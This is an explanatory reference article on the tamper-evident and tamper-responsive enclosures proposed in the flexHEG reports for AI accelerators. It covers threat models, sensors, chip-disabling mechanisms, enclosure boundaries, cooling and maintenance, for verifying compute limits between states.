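# Secure Enclosures for AI Accelerators in the FlexHEG Reports

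## What the flexHEG reports propose and what the enclosure must do

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are a proposed security system for accelerators, the specialized chips (such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) that train and run advanced AI models. Each accelerator would sit in a sealed enclosure next to a small second processor, which would monitor the accelerator's work and issue signed statements about it. An AI developer could then prove to a regulator or a foreign government that it had trained no model above an agreed size, without showing anyone the model. States could also have the hardware block forbidden computations.

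The proposal responds to mistrust between states. A government that restrains its own AI companies wants evidence that its rivals do the same, but ordinary inspections would expose commercial and military secrets, and there is no third party that all the major powers would trust to inspect and keep those secrets. Accelerators are a convenient place to build in a substitute for inspections, because frontier AI development needs huge numbers of them and their supply chain is concentrated.

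The concept came from David "davidad" Dalrymple, and four documents develop it. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and Dalrymple wrote the interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), dated August 23, 2024, which sketched one design and assessed its feasibility. Ammann and Dalrymple listed their affiliation as the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. ARIA then commissioned three longer reports, dated April 2025 and posted to the preprint server arXiv that June. Part I, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), has the same four authors and gives an overview. Part II, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers the engineering. Part III, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025),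 covers the agreements between states that the hardware might support.

### The processor and the box around it

The guarantee processor ("secure processor" in the interim report) would ideally be a small, open-source computer between the accelerator and everything outside. It reads the data and instructions that pass in and out, records the work, and signs statements about that work with a secret key. Guarantee processors on different devices can combine their records, so thousands of chips could jointly support a statement such as "this model took fewer than X floating-point operations to train" without revealing anything else. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one elementary calculation. The secure enclosure is the physical barrier around the guarantee processor, the accelerator and the accelerator's memory.

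Without the enclosure, the processor would be of little use, because the device's owner could tamper with it. Someone who receives a signed statement from a remote data center can check that the signature is valid, but the statement is reliable only if the key has never left the device and the processor received accurate information about what the accelerator did. An owner who can get inside could take the key and sign false statements, or alter the hardware so that a forbidden workload looks harmless. If the processor is meant to block forbidden workloads, the owner can also try to remove it from the system. The owner has years to attempt these attacks, in a building the owner controls.

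Software has the same weakness. Some processors and accelerators already offer "confidential computing", which encrypts data in use and attests to what software a machine has loaded. Petrie and Aarne think that verification tools built on this could arrive relatively soon and might be enough for domestic regulation. They doubt that such tools would withstand sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access, and they note that Nvidia did not claim that its own version would.

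### Design goals

The interim report by Petrie and colleagues lists 18 objectives, of which ten are properties the system must have and eight are constraints on cost, manufacture and operation. Part II has 25 goals. Many of them concern the guarantee processor or the software, but seven strongly affect what the enclosure must do.

| Goal | Petrie and colleagues, interim report | Petrie and Aarne, Part II |
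|---|---|---|
| Resistance to invasive attack | Circumvention ideally infeasible even with physical access; failing that, too costly per device to be worthwhile | Evidence of tampering, or a response that permanently disables the accelerator |
| Cooling | No significant hindrance | Ideally works with both air and liquid cooling |
| Cost | No significant rise in the cost of a GPU | No significant rise in the total cost of a data center |
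| Racks | Fits in a rack and allows dense networking | Fits common server configurations and existing interconnects |
| False alarms | Tolerable rate | Rare |
| Maintenance | Tolerable disruption to repair and replacement | Little loss of reliability, through regular maintenance or tolerance of partial failures |
| Readiness | Manufacture at scale in 2–4 years, ideally sooner | Large-scale deployment by 2027 |

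Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that "significant" in that list means a cost increase of 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% if regulation requires the system, and 20% if it has high-level backing. These are guesses about what buyers would tolerate and aren't based on any measured cost of an enclosure. In Part III, Aarne and Petrie consider letting rival blocs each add their own layer of protection, and suggest that an increase from 5% to 10% in overhead relative to the chip would not rule this out. The overhead would be a smaller share of the cost of the whole data center, but probably still more than a company would accept unless required to.

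The goals also conflict with one another. A barrier that keeps every tool out must still let heat escape, up to 1,200 watts per chip for Nvidia's B200. A sensor set to catch the faintest intrusion will also respond to some harmless disturbances, and in designs that respond to tampering by destroying the accelerator, each false alarm destroys a chip. Because the enclosure can disable hardware, the interim report adds the constraint that no attacker should be able to trigger the tamper response on many devices at once. In Part I, Petrie and colleagues address this by separating the tamper-response system from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the response remotely.

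### Four settings and two kinds of adversary

How strong the enclosure must be depends on the adversary. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to go undetected, while an overt adversary is willing to break the rules openly. Petrie and Aarne apply this distinction to four settings.

Domestic oversight is the mildest scenario. The adversary is a company that is subject to a national regulator and cheats in secret. Any employee might expose the scheme, so the company can tell only a few trusted people. If inspectors visit at random, the company can detectably tamper with only as many devices as it could plausibly report lost. The reference case is Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees. Petrie and Aarne count it among the larger known deceptions of this type.

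In treaty verification, the adversary is a state. It still acts covertly, since a state prepared to break the treaty openly would have no reason to fake compliance. But it can assign hundreds of specialists to defeating the enclosure, and it may have helped design the enclosure, which would give it a chance to plant a weakness. Aarne and Petrie think this danger could require an entirely new, jointly designed enclosure, with each side justifying every choice to the other, because physical defenses are harder to verify by formal proof than software is.

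In treaty enforcement, the devices themselves block forbidden work. A state trying to get around the block may act covertly or overtly. If it acts overtly, it could assign thousands of experts to the problem and apply whatever they found to all its accelerators.

The remaining setting is protecting AI systems from theft. Here the owner wants the enclosure to hold, and the attacker is an outsider or a rogue employee trying to steal a model's weights, the numbers learned in training and needed to run the model.

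A tamper-evident enclosure can be enough against a covert adversary, one that cheats only when it expects to escape notice. The enclosure does not stop a breach, but an inspector can see afterwards that one took place, which deters such an adversary. For verification, Petrie and Aarne ask only that tampering with a large number of devices could not go undetected. Guarantees about future use need a tamper-responsive enclosure, which senses a breach as it happens and permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker can bypass the guarantee logic or extract the keys. Protecting weights also requires an immediate response, but the urgent step is to erase the data and keys. The chip may survive, provided that someone learns of the breach and investigates before using the chip again. The interim design would have destroyed the accelerator after any tampering. By Part I, Petrie and colleagues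 had made destruction optional, and only the wiping of secrets remained standard.

If a treaty relies on verification, a state that openly leaves it stops sending statements. Broken seals no longer matter because the state is hiding nothing, and its accelerators will run whatever it likes. The other parties learn of the exit at once and can drop their own restraint in response. If the devices instead enforce a ruleset that no single state can rewrite, they keep enforcing it after a state leaves. The departing state would open enclosures that were only tamper-evident and run the accelerators without restrictions. If the enclosures are self-disabling, it must either defeat the protection without triggering it or start producing unrestricted chips, which is slow enough to give others time to react.

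This does not settle which treaty is safer. Aarne and Petrie worry about a state that secretly finds a way to free large numbers of devices quickly, while its rivals' chips stay bound by the rules. They model the choice as a game between two blocs. Remaining in the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, winning an AI race is worth *U*, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. An unrestricted race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*. If it does not, the bloc that defected first wins with probability *w*. Neither side gains by defecting as long as

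*U* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1.

With *U* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, the agreement holds if *w* stays below 0.74. Under a verification treaty, quick detection keeps *w* near one half because the other side can respond in kind. Secretly defeating an enclosure under an enforced ruleset would raise *w*, so Aarne and Petrie lean toward verification as the more stable arrangement. The numbers are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. At *U* = 2, *w* must stay below about 0.56.

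The number of devices an attacker must compromise matters as much as the attacker's identity. Stealing a model's weights may take only one. Breaking rules on how people deploy or fine-tune a model takes at least a few, and escaping a limit on large-scale computation could take thousands or even millions. Random inspection is therefore very good at catching attempts to escape a compute limit but nearly useless against weight theft. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a factory that tests one finished device in a thousand. If each device is inspected with probability *p*, the chance of inspecting at least one of *n* compromised devices is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 63% for 1,000 compromised devices. By the same formula, it is over 99% for 5,000 and 0.1% for one. These figures are detection rates only if inspection always reveals the compromise.

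### How much protection is enough

Petrie and Aarne do not ask for an unbreakable enclosure. Taken together with the threat settings, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A would-be cheat compares what it would gain with what cheating would cost, including the cost of discovery.
2. The enclosure raises that cost for every device, in equipment, skilled labor and ruined chips.
3. Escaping a compute limit requires many devices, so the cost multiplies.
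4. Inspections, intelligence agencies and incentives for whistleblowers add a risk of exposure, and exposure invites retaliation.
5. The protection is therefore good enough once the total cost exceeds the gain for most actors in most circumstances.

The fourth premise has some support. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to search satellite images for unexplained facilities and to watch for AI researchers whose behavior suddenly changes, much as agencies have helped find undeclared nuclear sites. They also suggest that devices could log when they were switched off, so owners would have to explain any gap in which someone might have tampered with the device.

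The second and third premises are less certain, because nobody has quantified the cost per device. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether state attackers could compromise the best existing enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that they likely could, and found the cost of compromising each additional device difficult to estimate. The argument depends on that cost. If a state spends heavily on learning to defeat the first enclosure and very little on each one after it, having to defeat thousands raises the total cost by much less than the argument needs. The state's gain could also be enormous, since the proposal assumes that AI may prove as dangerous as nuclear technology.

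The argument is therefore strongest when the adversary is a covert state that needs many chips. It is weaker when the adversary is an overt state, which has already accepted exposure, or a thief who needs only one device. In those two situations, the enclosure itself must provide most of the protection.

### The original vision and its revision

As Petrie and colleagues describe it in Part I, Dalrymple's original idea was a device that would enforce a multilaterally agreed ruleset automatically, contain no software bugs and withstand any physical tampering. It would need no inspectors and report to no authority, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, sets the same standard, with no technically viable way to bypass the check and leave the device working, even through highly sophisticated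 tampering. According to the memo, such a device should remove the need for chip registries, geolocation and human inspections.

In the February talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) gave a similarly strict specification. He conceded that anyone can crush a machine or slice it open, but said that it should then "fail bricked", leaving neither a useful chip nor accessible data. He thought a project run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, had shown that software free of exploitable bugs is possible, but he considered securing hardware against physical and electromagnetic attack "less clearly possible".

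Two months later Part I, which Dalrymple co-wrote, relaxed the vision for at least the first generations of the technology. Some of the reasons are unrelated to the enclosure. A chip cannot detect malicious intent, and many safety properties of AI models are not yet defined precisely enough to check automatically, so owners would have to share some information with authorities anyway. Dalrymple had also wanted permanent limits on what future rules could contain, which would require a formal language for rules and a layer of firmware that is correct from the start and never changes. States might also see a binding international ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty.

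The reason that does concern the enclosure is that the original vision requires everyone to believe the tamper protection is essentially flawless. Petrie and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could justify this belief before the technology has seen wide use. Early devices would therefore need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a registry of who holds each device and where. Such a registry gives up much of the privacy that the original design promised. According to Aarne and Petrie, dropping it would require perfectly tamper-proof devices that disable themselves beyond repair, rules that the hardware can always enforce, and no concern about unprotected chips elsewhere. They allow that these conditions might eventually be met, but consider it very unlikely by the time states first rely on flexHEG in earnest.

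## How an enclosure would detect tampering and disable a chip

Inspecting early flexHEG devices is worthwhile only if the inspector can tell whether someone has opened and reclosed the enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure makes this possible but does nothing else. The flexHEG reports also describe enclosures that act without an inspector. Some contain a physically unclonable function (PUF), which ties a secret key to the enclosure's condition, so damage destroys the key. Others are tamper-responsive and rely on powered sensors. Designers could combine all three approaches.

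### Seals, locks and cameras

Nuclear inspectors put seals on containers and equipment and leave cameras running between visits. Petrie and Aarne think these methods could be fairly simple to adapt, since data centers typically have round-the-clock cameras already. A tamper-evident enclosure doesn't have to respond at the moment of a breach, so it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, which should make it quicker and simpler to build than a tamper-responsive one.

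Another option besides seals and locks is to mount components so that taking them apart and putting them back leaves obvious signs, as O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They also suggest setting components in materials that resist cutting and reworking, which would raise the cost of modifying devices on an industrial scale. The paper grew out of an August 2024 workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers, and Petrie is one of its authors.

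Petrie and Aarne mention Cold War seals that could apparently be defeated, but they doubt that anyone could do this to a large fraction of a data center's accelerators without detection. They also recommend layering several kinds of protection. A technician may have a good reason to break a seal during a repair, so the access rules must keep repairs from becoming a cover for tampering. In the treaty settings, the building's owner is the one suspected of cheating, so inspectors would need to control the cameras or have some way to authenticate the footage.

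A broken seal has no effect until someone looks at it, so Petrie and colleagues, in the interim report, consider tamper evidence useful only where inspectors can reach the accelerators and nobody needs to stop misuse immediately.

### Keys that depend on an intact enclosure

Manufacturing leaves small random differences between objects of the same design. A physical unclonable function (PUF) measures some of these differences and computes a secret key from them. The device can repeat the measurement whenever it needs the key, so it does not have to store the key while switched off, and someone who scans the idle device finds no stored key to copy.

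PUFs usually measure memory cells on a chip, so they don't protect the rest of the chip from tampering. Petrie and Aarne consider measuring the enclosure instead, for example the electrical properties of a conductive mesh inside its wall. Cutting the mesh would change the measurements, and the device could no longer compute from them the key it needs to sign statements about its work and decrypt its stored data. This works without a battery, which is useful while a device is in storage or being shipped to a customer.

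However, generating the key this way may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. The delay matters most when the device is running, because the key is already in memory. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design in which the circuit that measured the enclosure switches to monitoring it continuously once the device has its key, and deletes the key and any decrypted data if it detects tampering. The PUF still protects the device while it is off.

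Losing the key stops people from using the chip only if the chip cannot run without something that the key unlocks. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting the chip's firmware (the low-level code that operates it) or the finely tuned settings that its circuits need. But a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak the firmware, and an attacker who obtained it once could revive every chip they had opened. Settings that differ from chip to chip would be harder to leak in bulk, but an attacker who learned the tuning procedure could work them out again. Petrie and Aarne therefore think that a PUF may not be enough to stop a sophisticated adversary from using the chip in the future.

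An attacker with advanced equipment might also be able to read the key while the device is using it, because the key must then be in readable form. One defense is to lay out the enclosure so that nobody can reach the relevant circuits without first destroying the PUF.

### Sensors, batteries and the course of a breach

Tamper-responsive enclosures often use a similar mesh but measure it continuously. A conductor winds back and forth through the wall, and a circuit monitors its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage) or its resistance. Breaking or moving the conductor changes the reading. Another approach fills the enclosure with radio waves and measures how they reflect and spread, which depends on the exact shape of everything inside. This could detect an object that enters without touching the mesh, but when the flexHEG reports appeared, the prototype they cite had been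 tested only with metal probes.

Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for radiation, laser light, temperature, the rate at which temperature changes, and abrupt changes in voltage. The sensors would form a distributed network, and each could trigger the response independently, so an attacker could not prevent it by disabling a single part. O'Gara and colleagues go further and suggest protections that check and trigger one another, which would prevent an attacker from studying them one at a time.

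The sensors need power even when the accelerator has none, so the enclosure needs a battery. Placing the battery outside the wall saves space and makes it easier to replace, but an attacker could disconnect it. Petrie and colleagues therefore specify in the interim report that losing battery power also triggers the tamper response, which means that a flat battery would trigger it too. For the same reason, devices might need continuous power during shipping, which O'Gara and colleagues compare to the refrigeration of perishable goods.

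Suppose that someone cuts into the enclosure of a running accelerator. In a design that combines these elements, the response would go roughly as follows:

1. The cut breaks a line in the mesh, and its resistance moves outside the permitted range.
2. The monitoring circuit detects the change and triggers the response without consulting the guarantee processor.
3. The device erases its secret keys, which it keeps in protected, battery-powered registers, and wipes other confidential data.
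4. If the device is also set to disable itself, stored energy permanently damages the accelerator.
5. The device can no longer sign anything, so the regular "all OK" message that Petrie and Aarne propose stops arriving, and someone investigates.

Steps 3 and 4 must finish before the intruder can reach the circuits involved. The last step relies on the absence of a signal because a compromised device might be unable to raise an alarm. If the intruder had cut the building's power first, the battery would have kept the sensors working.

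### Erasing secrets and disabling the chip

Erasing the keys leaves the accelerator working, so guarantees about future use also require the device to disable the chip. Deleting a key that the chip needs to start is an intermediate option. According to O'Gara and colleagues, some commercial security modules already do this, but it has the weakness described above for PUFs because the silicon is undamaged.

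The flexHEG reports discuss four ways of disabling the accelerator.

| Method | Suitable for retrofitting? | Main hazard or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitor discharge | Yes, with fairly simple additions outside the main chip | Needs enough stored charge at the moment of the breach |
| Antifuses | No, the chip's designers must build them in | Unclear whether an attacker could repair them quickly and in large numbers |
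| Nanothermite | Needs no new chip design, but manufacturers would add it during packaging | Possible safety hazard and more complicated manufacturing |
| Wiping boot memory | Probably, since it is a stopgap for early systems | Leaves the chip physically intact |

Capacitors would charge during normal operation and, after a breach, expose critical parts of the chip to a higher voltage than they can tolerate. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good option for retrofitting because it does not require changes to the main chip.

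An antifuse is an open connection that a high voltage permanently closes. Designers would spread thousands or millions of antifuses through the accelerator, for instance among its multiplication circuits, so that closing them would stop those circuits from working. Nearby capacitors would supply the energy. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues judged that manufacturers could probably produce this mechanism, although the specific circuits still had to be designed. They wanted a method that was easy to manufacture, hard for an adversary to disable and free of significant new safety hazards.

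Nanothermite is a reactive material that releases intense heat when a small electrical pulse ignites it. Igniting a thin layer on the chip's surface would destroy critical components. The damage would be obvious and might make the chip harder to reverse-engineer. However, Petrie and Aarne call the approach more experimental, and a poorly designed version could endanger people nearby. O'Gara and colleagues list even more drastic research ideas, including releasing acid onto the silicon and using a material that expands when heated and shatters the chip.

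In Part I, Petrie and colleagues suggest wiping boot memory, which holds the code that starts the device. They call this a "makeshift" mechanism, for early systems that rely on locks, seals, cameras and simple sensors. It would inconvenience a thief, but a state that could obtain the missing code and write it back might get the accelerator working again.

The methods expected to be most effective would therefore take owners longer to adopt. Petrie and Aarne call antifuses "highly effective", but antifuses would protect only chips designed around them. For accelerators already in use, capacitor discharge looks like the most promising way to cause permanent damage, though the flexHEG reports cite no test of it on an AI accelerator.

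### Remote triggers and false alarms

In Part I, Petrie and colleagues require the system that detects and responds to tampering to be self-contained, with its own sensors and trigger, and separate from the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor communicates with the outside world and accepts firmware updates. If it could also order the chip's destruction, anyone who found a flaw in it or gained control of the update process might be able to destroy thousands of accelerators at once. Keeping the two separate would also address part of the public worry about "kill switches".

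The requirement covers destruction but still allows some forms of remote control. Under some configurations, for example, the guarantee processor would block an accelerator that had missed a compulsory firmware update, though the owner could restore it by installing the update. Separation also depends on honest manufacturing. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might hide a sabotage function in the devices, triggered by a particular signal or timer, so buyers would need to verify that the finished hardware matches the design. Isolating the response system from outside access also means that nobody can remotely correct a sensor that turns out to be too sensitive.

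Such corrections might well be necessary. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues note that GPUs reach high temperatures, which may alter the calibration of tamper sensors. They say that the false-alarm rate will depend on calibration and needs thorough testing, but they do not estimate it. Letting sensors trigger the response independently adds to the problem, because any one of them could raise a false alarm.

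O'Gara and colleagues note that even a low false-alarm rate per chip could cause operational problems in a cluster of thousands. For example, if each accelerator had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm per year, a developer with 100,000 accelerators would face about 100 false alarms a year, or two a week. If the response disables the chip, the developer loses an accelerator each time. If it only erases secrets, the accelerator survives, but the job running on it may fail, and someone must rule out a real breach before giving the device new keys. A disturbance that affects a whole building, such as a cooling failure, could be much worse if it set off many enclosures at once.

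### How strong existing enclosures are

The best evidence that tamper-responsive enclosures work comes from a small commercial market. IBM and Private Machines sell devices that protect cryptographic keys and are certified at level 4 of FIPS 140, the highest level of this US government standard. Petrie and Aarne counted four such devices in April 2025. Level 4 requires a protective envelope that detects penetration from any direction and immediately erases unencrypted keys. The device must also withstand, or respond safely to, voltages and temperatures outside its normal range.

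According to *Certificate #3932* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a physical tamper event immediately erases the secrets in Private Machines' ENFORCER R1, a stand-alone unit. NIST's *Certificate #4558* covers the IBM 4770-001, a card that plugs into a server. The interim report describes the IBM and Private Machines products as certified under the newest version of the standard, FIPS 140-3. However, the IBM model it cites appears under the older FIPS 140-2 in sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module*, an entry in a public database of security certificates.

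The difference matters because the older certificates have been expiring. NIST scheduled all remaining FIPS 140-2 validations to move to its historical list on September 21, 2026, the day the 4770-001's certificate was also due to expire. Private Machines had a successor, the ENFORCER R2, awaiting review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. A certificate can expire without anyone having found a flaw. An earlier IBM model, the 4767, moved to the historical list only because its certificate had reached its end date, according to NIST's *Certificate #3164*.

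To earn Level 4 certification, an enclosure must detect intrusion and erase its keys in time during laboratory tests. The device does not have to destroy itself, and a state could attack it much harder than a laboratory does, because it could buy many copies and study them for years. Researchers broke an older IBM coprocessor, but nobody has publicly broken the current IBM and Private Machines devices. That is only modestly reassuring, since a state that had broken one would have good reason to keep it secret.

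The makers also publish little about how their defenses work. Petrie and Aarne attribute this to the hardware security industry relying partly on secrecy, in a field where attackers have more of an advantage than in cryptography. FlexHEG could not rely on secrecy in the same way, because rival states would want to examine the design before trusting it. An enclosure that has resisted attacks while its design was secret might resist them less well once the design was public.

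It is also unclear how well these protections would transfer to accelerators. A GPU gives off far more heat than a cryptographic card and may have more numerous or more delicate data connections, all of which must pass through the enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had not yet extensively tested existing anti-tamper techniques on the high-performance chips used to train AI. Much of the literature concerns low-power smart cards and microcontrollers, whereas AI chips draw hundreds of watts. Proper tests may need the cooperation of chip designers, and where that is unavailable, O'Gara and colleagues suggest starting with reprogrammable chips.

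Petrie and Aarne judged in April 2025 that states could likely compromise the best enclosures, which the interim report had called unclear. They did not cite a new attack or test to explain the change. Both reports describe the best enclosures as very difficult to circumvent, based on the public literature, and Part II elsewhere still calls it unclear how the IBM and Private Machines devices would fare against state-backed attackers. The later wording is therefore best read as a revised expert judgement. Petrie and Aarne suggest that governments with access to classified information may be better placed to assess whether an enclosure could withstand an openly hostile state.

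The cost of defeating each additional device is unknown, but O'Gara and colleagues suggest two ways to keep it from falling after the first successful attack. Accelerators may stay in use for only about three years, so if each new generation fixes the weaknesses of the last, attackers would have to keep developing new methods. Manufacturers could also vary the design so that an attack that works on one version fails on others. Neither measure would do much against a thief who needs to open only one enclosure.

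## Enclosing a chip, a board, a server or a rack

An attacker gains more by opening an enclosure that holds more accelerators. The security boundary separates what the enclosure protects from what lies outside it. Petrie and Aarne consider drawing this boundary around a single chip, its circuit board, a server tray, a rack or an entire data center, but do not settle on one. A small enclosure limits the damage from a breach and makes repairs easier, but a large one needs less custom engineering.

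Much of the discussion in the FlexHEG reports refers to Nvidia's NVL72, which joins 72 Blackwell accelerators into one liquid-cooled system that fills one or two racks. The accelerators sit in compute trays, flat drawers that each hold two circuit boards with two accelerators apiece. Fast links called NVLink connect every accelerator to nine separately housed switches, so any accelerator can exchange data with any other. Network cards connect the system to the rest of the data center.

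The table compares the five boundaries, using the one-rack NVL72 as the example for trays and racks. Several entries are inferred from the NVL72's layout, not stated by Petrie and Aarne.

| Boundary | What is inside | Links to encrypt | Retrofit? | Repairs | Accelerators exposed by one breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The accelerator chip, with or without its memory | Everything that leaves the chip | No, it is part of manufacturing | Replace the chip or its board | 1 |
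| Accelerator board | Chip, memory and guarantee processor | NVLink and network | Possible, but each board needs its own design | Swap the board | 1 (2 on an NVL72 board) |
| Server tray | Accelerators, ordinary processors and network cards | NVLink and network | Easier, if the enclosure has standard dimensions | Swap the tray | 4 |
| Rack | All trays and the NVLink switches | Network only | Easier, if the enclosure has standard dimensions | Open the rack, or leave failed parts in place | 72 |
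| Data center | The whole building | Links to other sites | Yes, with locks, seals and cameras | Technicians work inside under supervision | Thousands or more |

### Links that cross the boundary

An attacker can read or alter data outside the enclosure unless the device encrypts it, so a smaller enclosure requires more encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate, to an order of magnitude, how much computing power this would take on Nvidia's earlier H100 accelerator. They assume that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte and compare the total with the chip's peak of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory, at 3,000 gigabytes a second, would take about 11% of that peak. The figure is about 3% for NVLink, at 900 gigabytes a second, and 0.5% for the slower connection to the wider network.

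Eleven percent is a lot for a system whose designers hope to add only a few percent to costs, so a chip-level enclosure would probably have to include the memory. A board or tray enclosure leaves NVLink exposed. Switches that perform calculations on the data passing through them would also have to decrypt it first, so they would need their own guarantee processors and protection. An enclosure around a whole NVL72 rack avoids both problems because the NVLink switches are inside.

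Even with a boundary around each building, the largest clusters would still need encryption between buildings. A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably spans several buildings, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), an account of training at Meta.

### One accelerator or many

In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues centered their design on one accelerator per enclosure, which they considered the simplest way to make sure that every accelerator carries out its guarantees, though perhaps not the most efficient. They objected to larger enclosures for two reasons. First, GPUs fail often, and repairing one in a shared enclosure without weakening security could be very complicated, whereas operators could swap a singly enclosed accelerator as they do now. Second, an attacker would have to defeat only one enclosure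 to reach several GPUs. Freeing 10,000 accelerators would take 10,000 breaches if each had its own enclosure, but only 139 if each enclosure held a rack of 72.

Petrie and Aarne keep both objections in Part II, and add that a larger surface has more room for flaws. Still, they expect larger enclosures to be faster to design and deploy, because these do not have to fit tightly around a particular accelerator. An enclosure with the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack would be even easier to deploy. NVL72 uses an open rack standard called MGX, so an enclosure built to that standard might also fit later systems that follow it. A board-level enclosure has to accommodate the connectors, heat output and layout of one product. NVL72 puts two accelerators on each board, so enclosing them individually may require redesigning the board.

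The same reasoning applies to the early systems that Petrie and colleagues imagine in Part I, in which a single modified network card could act as the guarantee processor for a server or a small group of servers.

Larger enclosures have an advantage for inspectors too. About 1,400 NVL72 racks hold 100,000 accelerators, so a team that can examine 1,000 enclosures a year could cover most of the racks, but only 1% of the accelerators if each had its own enclosure. A rack takes longer to examine, but probably not 72 times as long if the inspector only has to check its outer wall. Rack enclosures are therefore more attractive for treaty verification than they would seem from the attacker's economics alone.

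### Getting the heat out

Nearly all the electricity that an accelerator uses turns into heat, which has to cross the boundary somewhere. The wall can run between the chip and its cooler, or around both. Petrie and Aarne describe four arrangements:

- **A thin conductive layer.** The wall lies between the face of the chip and the cooling plate, so it must be very thin and conduct heat very well.
- **Air through metallized foam.** Air passes through the pores of the foam, which leaves no straight path into the enclosure. Radio sensing could detect changes to the foam's shape.
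- **Coolant pipes through the wall.** Liquid flows in and out, possibly through a similar protective layer at the point of entry.
- **A sealed loop.** Coolant circulates only inside the enclosure and passes its heat to a second liquid circuit through a heat exchanger at the wall.

The interim report includes a calculation that shows why a conductive wall must be thin. For heat flowing straight through a slab, the temperature difference between its two faces is

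Δ*T* = *P* × *L* ÷ (*k* × *A*),

where *P* is the power, *L* the thickness, *k* the conductivity of the material and *A* the area. Petrie and colleagues take a chip that gives off 700 watts over 820 mm² and a copper wall 2 cm thick. Copper has a conductivity of 401 watts per meter per degree, which gives a difference of about 42 °C. If the outside of the wall were at 20 °C, the chip would reach 62 °C.

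At the B200's 1,200 watts, the temperature difference over the same area rises to about 73 °C and the chip reaches 93 °C. But the difference is proportional to the wall's thickness, so a wall 2 mm thick would add only about 7 °C.

This one-dimensional model leaves out two factors that reduce the temperature difference. The B200 has two large dies instead of one, which roughly doubles the area and halves the difference, and heat also spreads sideways through copper, which lowers it further. The model also leaves out factors that make cooling harder. The joints between chip, wall and cooler resist the flow of heat, as would a sensor mesh embedded in the wall, and the cooler needs a temperature difference of its own. The calculation is therefore good evidence against thick solid walls, but it does not show that a thin wall full of sensors would work. Petrie and colleagues say specific designs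 need their own thermal calculations.

Meta's training paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that throughput varied by 1–2% over the day because higher midday temperatures affected GPU speeds. An enclosure that kept its chips slightly warmer might cause a similar loss permanently.

The cooling method also limits where the enclosure's boundary can go. A thin heat-conducting layer suits a chip or a board. Air cooling would suit NVL72 poorly, because NVL72 depends on liquid cooling to pack its accelerators closely and keep the cables between them short. A sealed loop suits a tray or rack, but the heat exchanger for an NVL72 rack would have to transfer about 86 kilowatts of heat from the accelerators alone, and any pumps inside the enclosure would add parts that could fail.

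### Repairs and spare capacity

Petrie and Aarne show how often hardware fails by citing Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used about 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 47 of the interruptions as planned and attributes about 78% of the other 419, or about 327, to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The hardware entries in its list of causes total 356, though, if they include network faults and unplanned maintenance on host machines.

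The higher count gives a rate per accelerator of

356 ÷ (16,000 × 54 days) × 365 days ≈ 0.15 faults a year.

At this rate, an enclosure with a single accelerator would have a fault every six or seven years, a four-accelerator tray about every 20 months, and a 72-accelerator rack about 11 times a year (ten with the lower count). These estimates are this reference's own, not from the flexHEG reports, and give a rough upper bound on how often someone would have to open the enclosure.

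Many faults would not require opening the enclosure. Some affect cables or switches outside it, and others disappear after a restart. A single bad component can also cause repeated interruptions. In a later Meta run, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent data corruption to seven machines. Llama 3 needed significant manual intervention only three times, but that figure describes getting the training job running again, and the failed hardware may still have needed repair.

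In Meta's newer data, the rate appears to vary a good deal between clusters. On about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, again with 78% due to hardware. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that is about six hardware interruptions a year for every 72 accelerators. For 100,000 GPUs, they report a failure every 18 minutes, or about 21 a year from all causes for every 72 accelerators. The bound of 11 therefore applies only to clusters about as reliable as the one that trained Llama 3.

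If nobody may open the rack, the share of faults that permanently disable an accelerator matters most. Over three years of use at the Llama 3 fault rate, the rack would lose more than a third of its accelerators if every fault were permanent, and about three accelerators if one in ten were. The flexHEG reports do not estimate this share, and Petrie and Aarne say that maintenance frequency needs more investigation.

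They suggest building in spare capacity so that the system keeps working after a few failures, as solid-state drives do with spare regions of memory. AI developers already keep spares, though outside any sealed enclosure. *LLM360 K2* (2025), an openly documented language model, was trained on 60 machines with eight GPUs each, with four more machines in reserve. Hardware problems occurred almost every week, and machines from the reserve replaced those that failed. At the same ratio, an NVL72 rack would have four or five spare accelerators. That would cover the one-in-ten case but not a much worse one, and the spares would be a significant cost if they sat idle.

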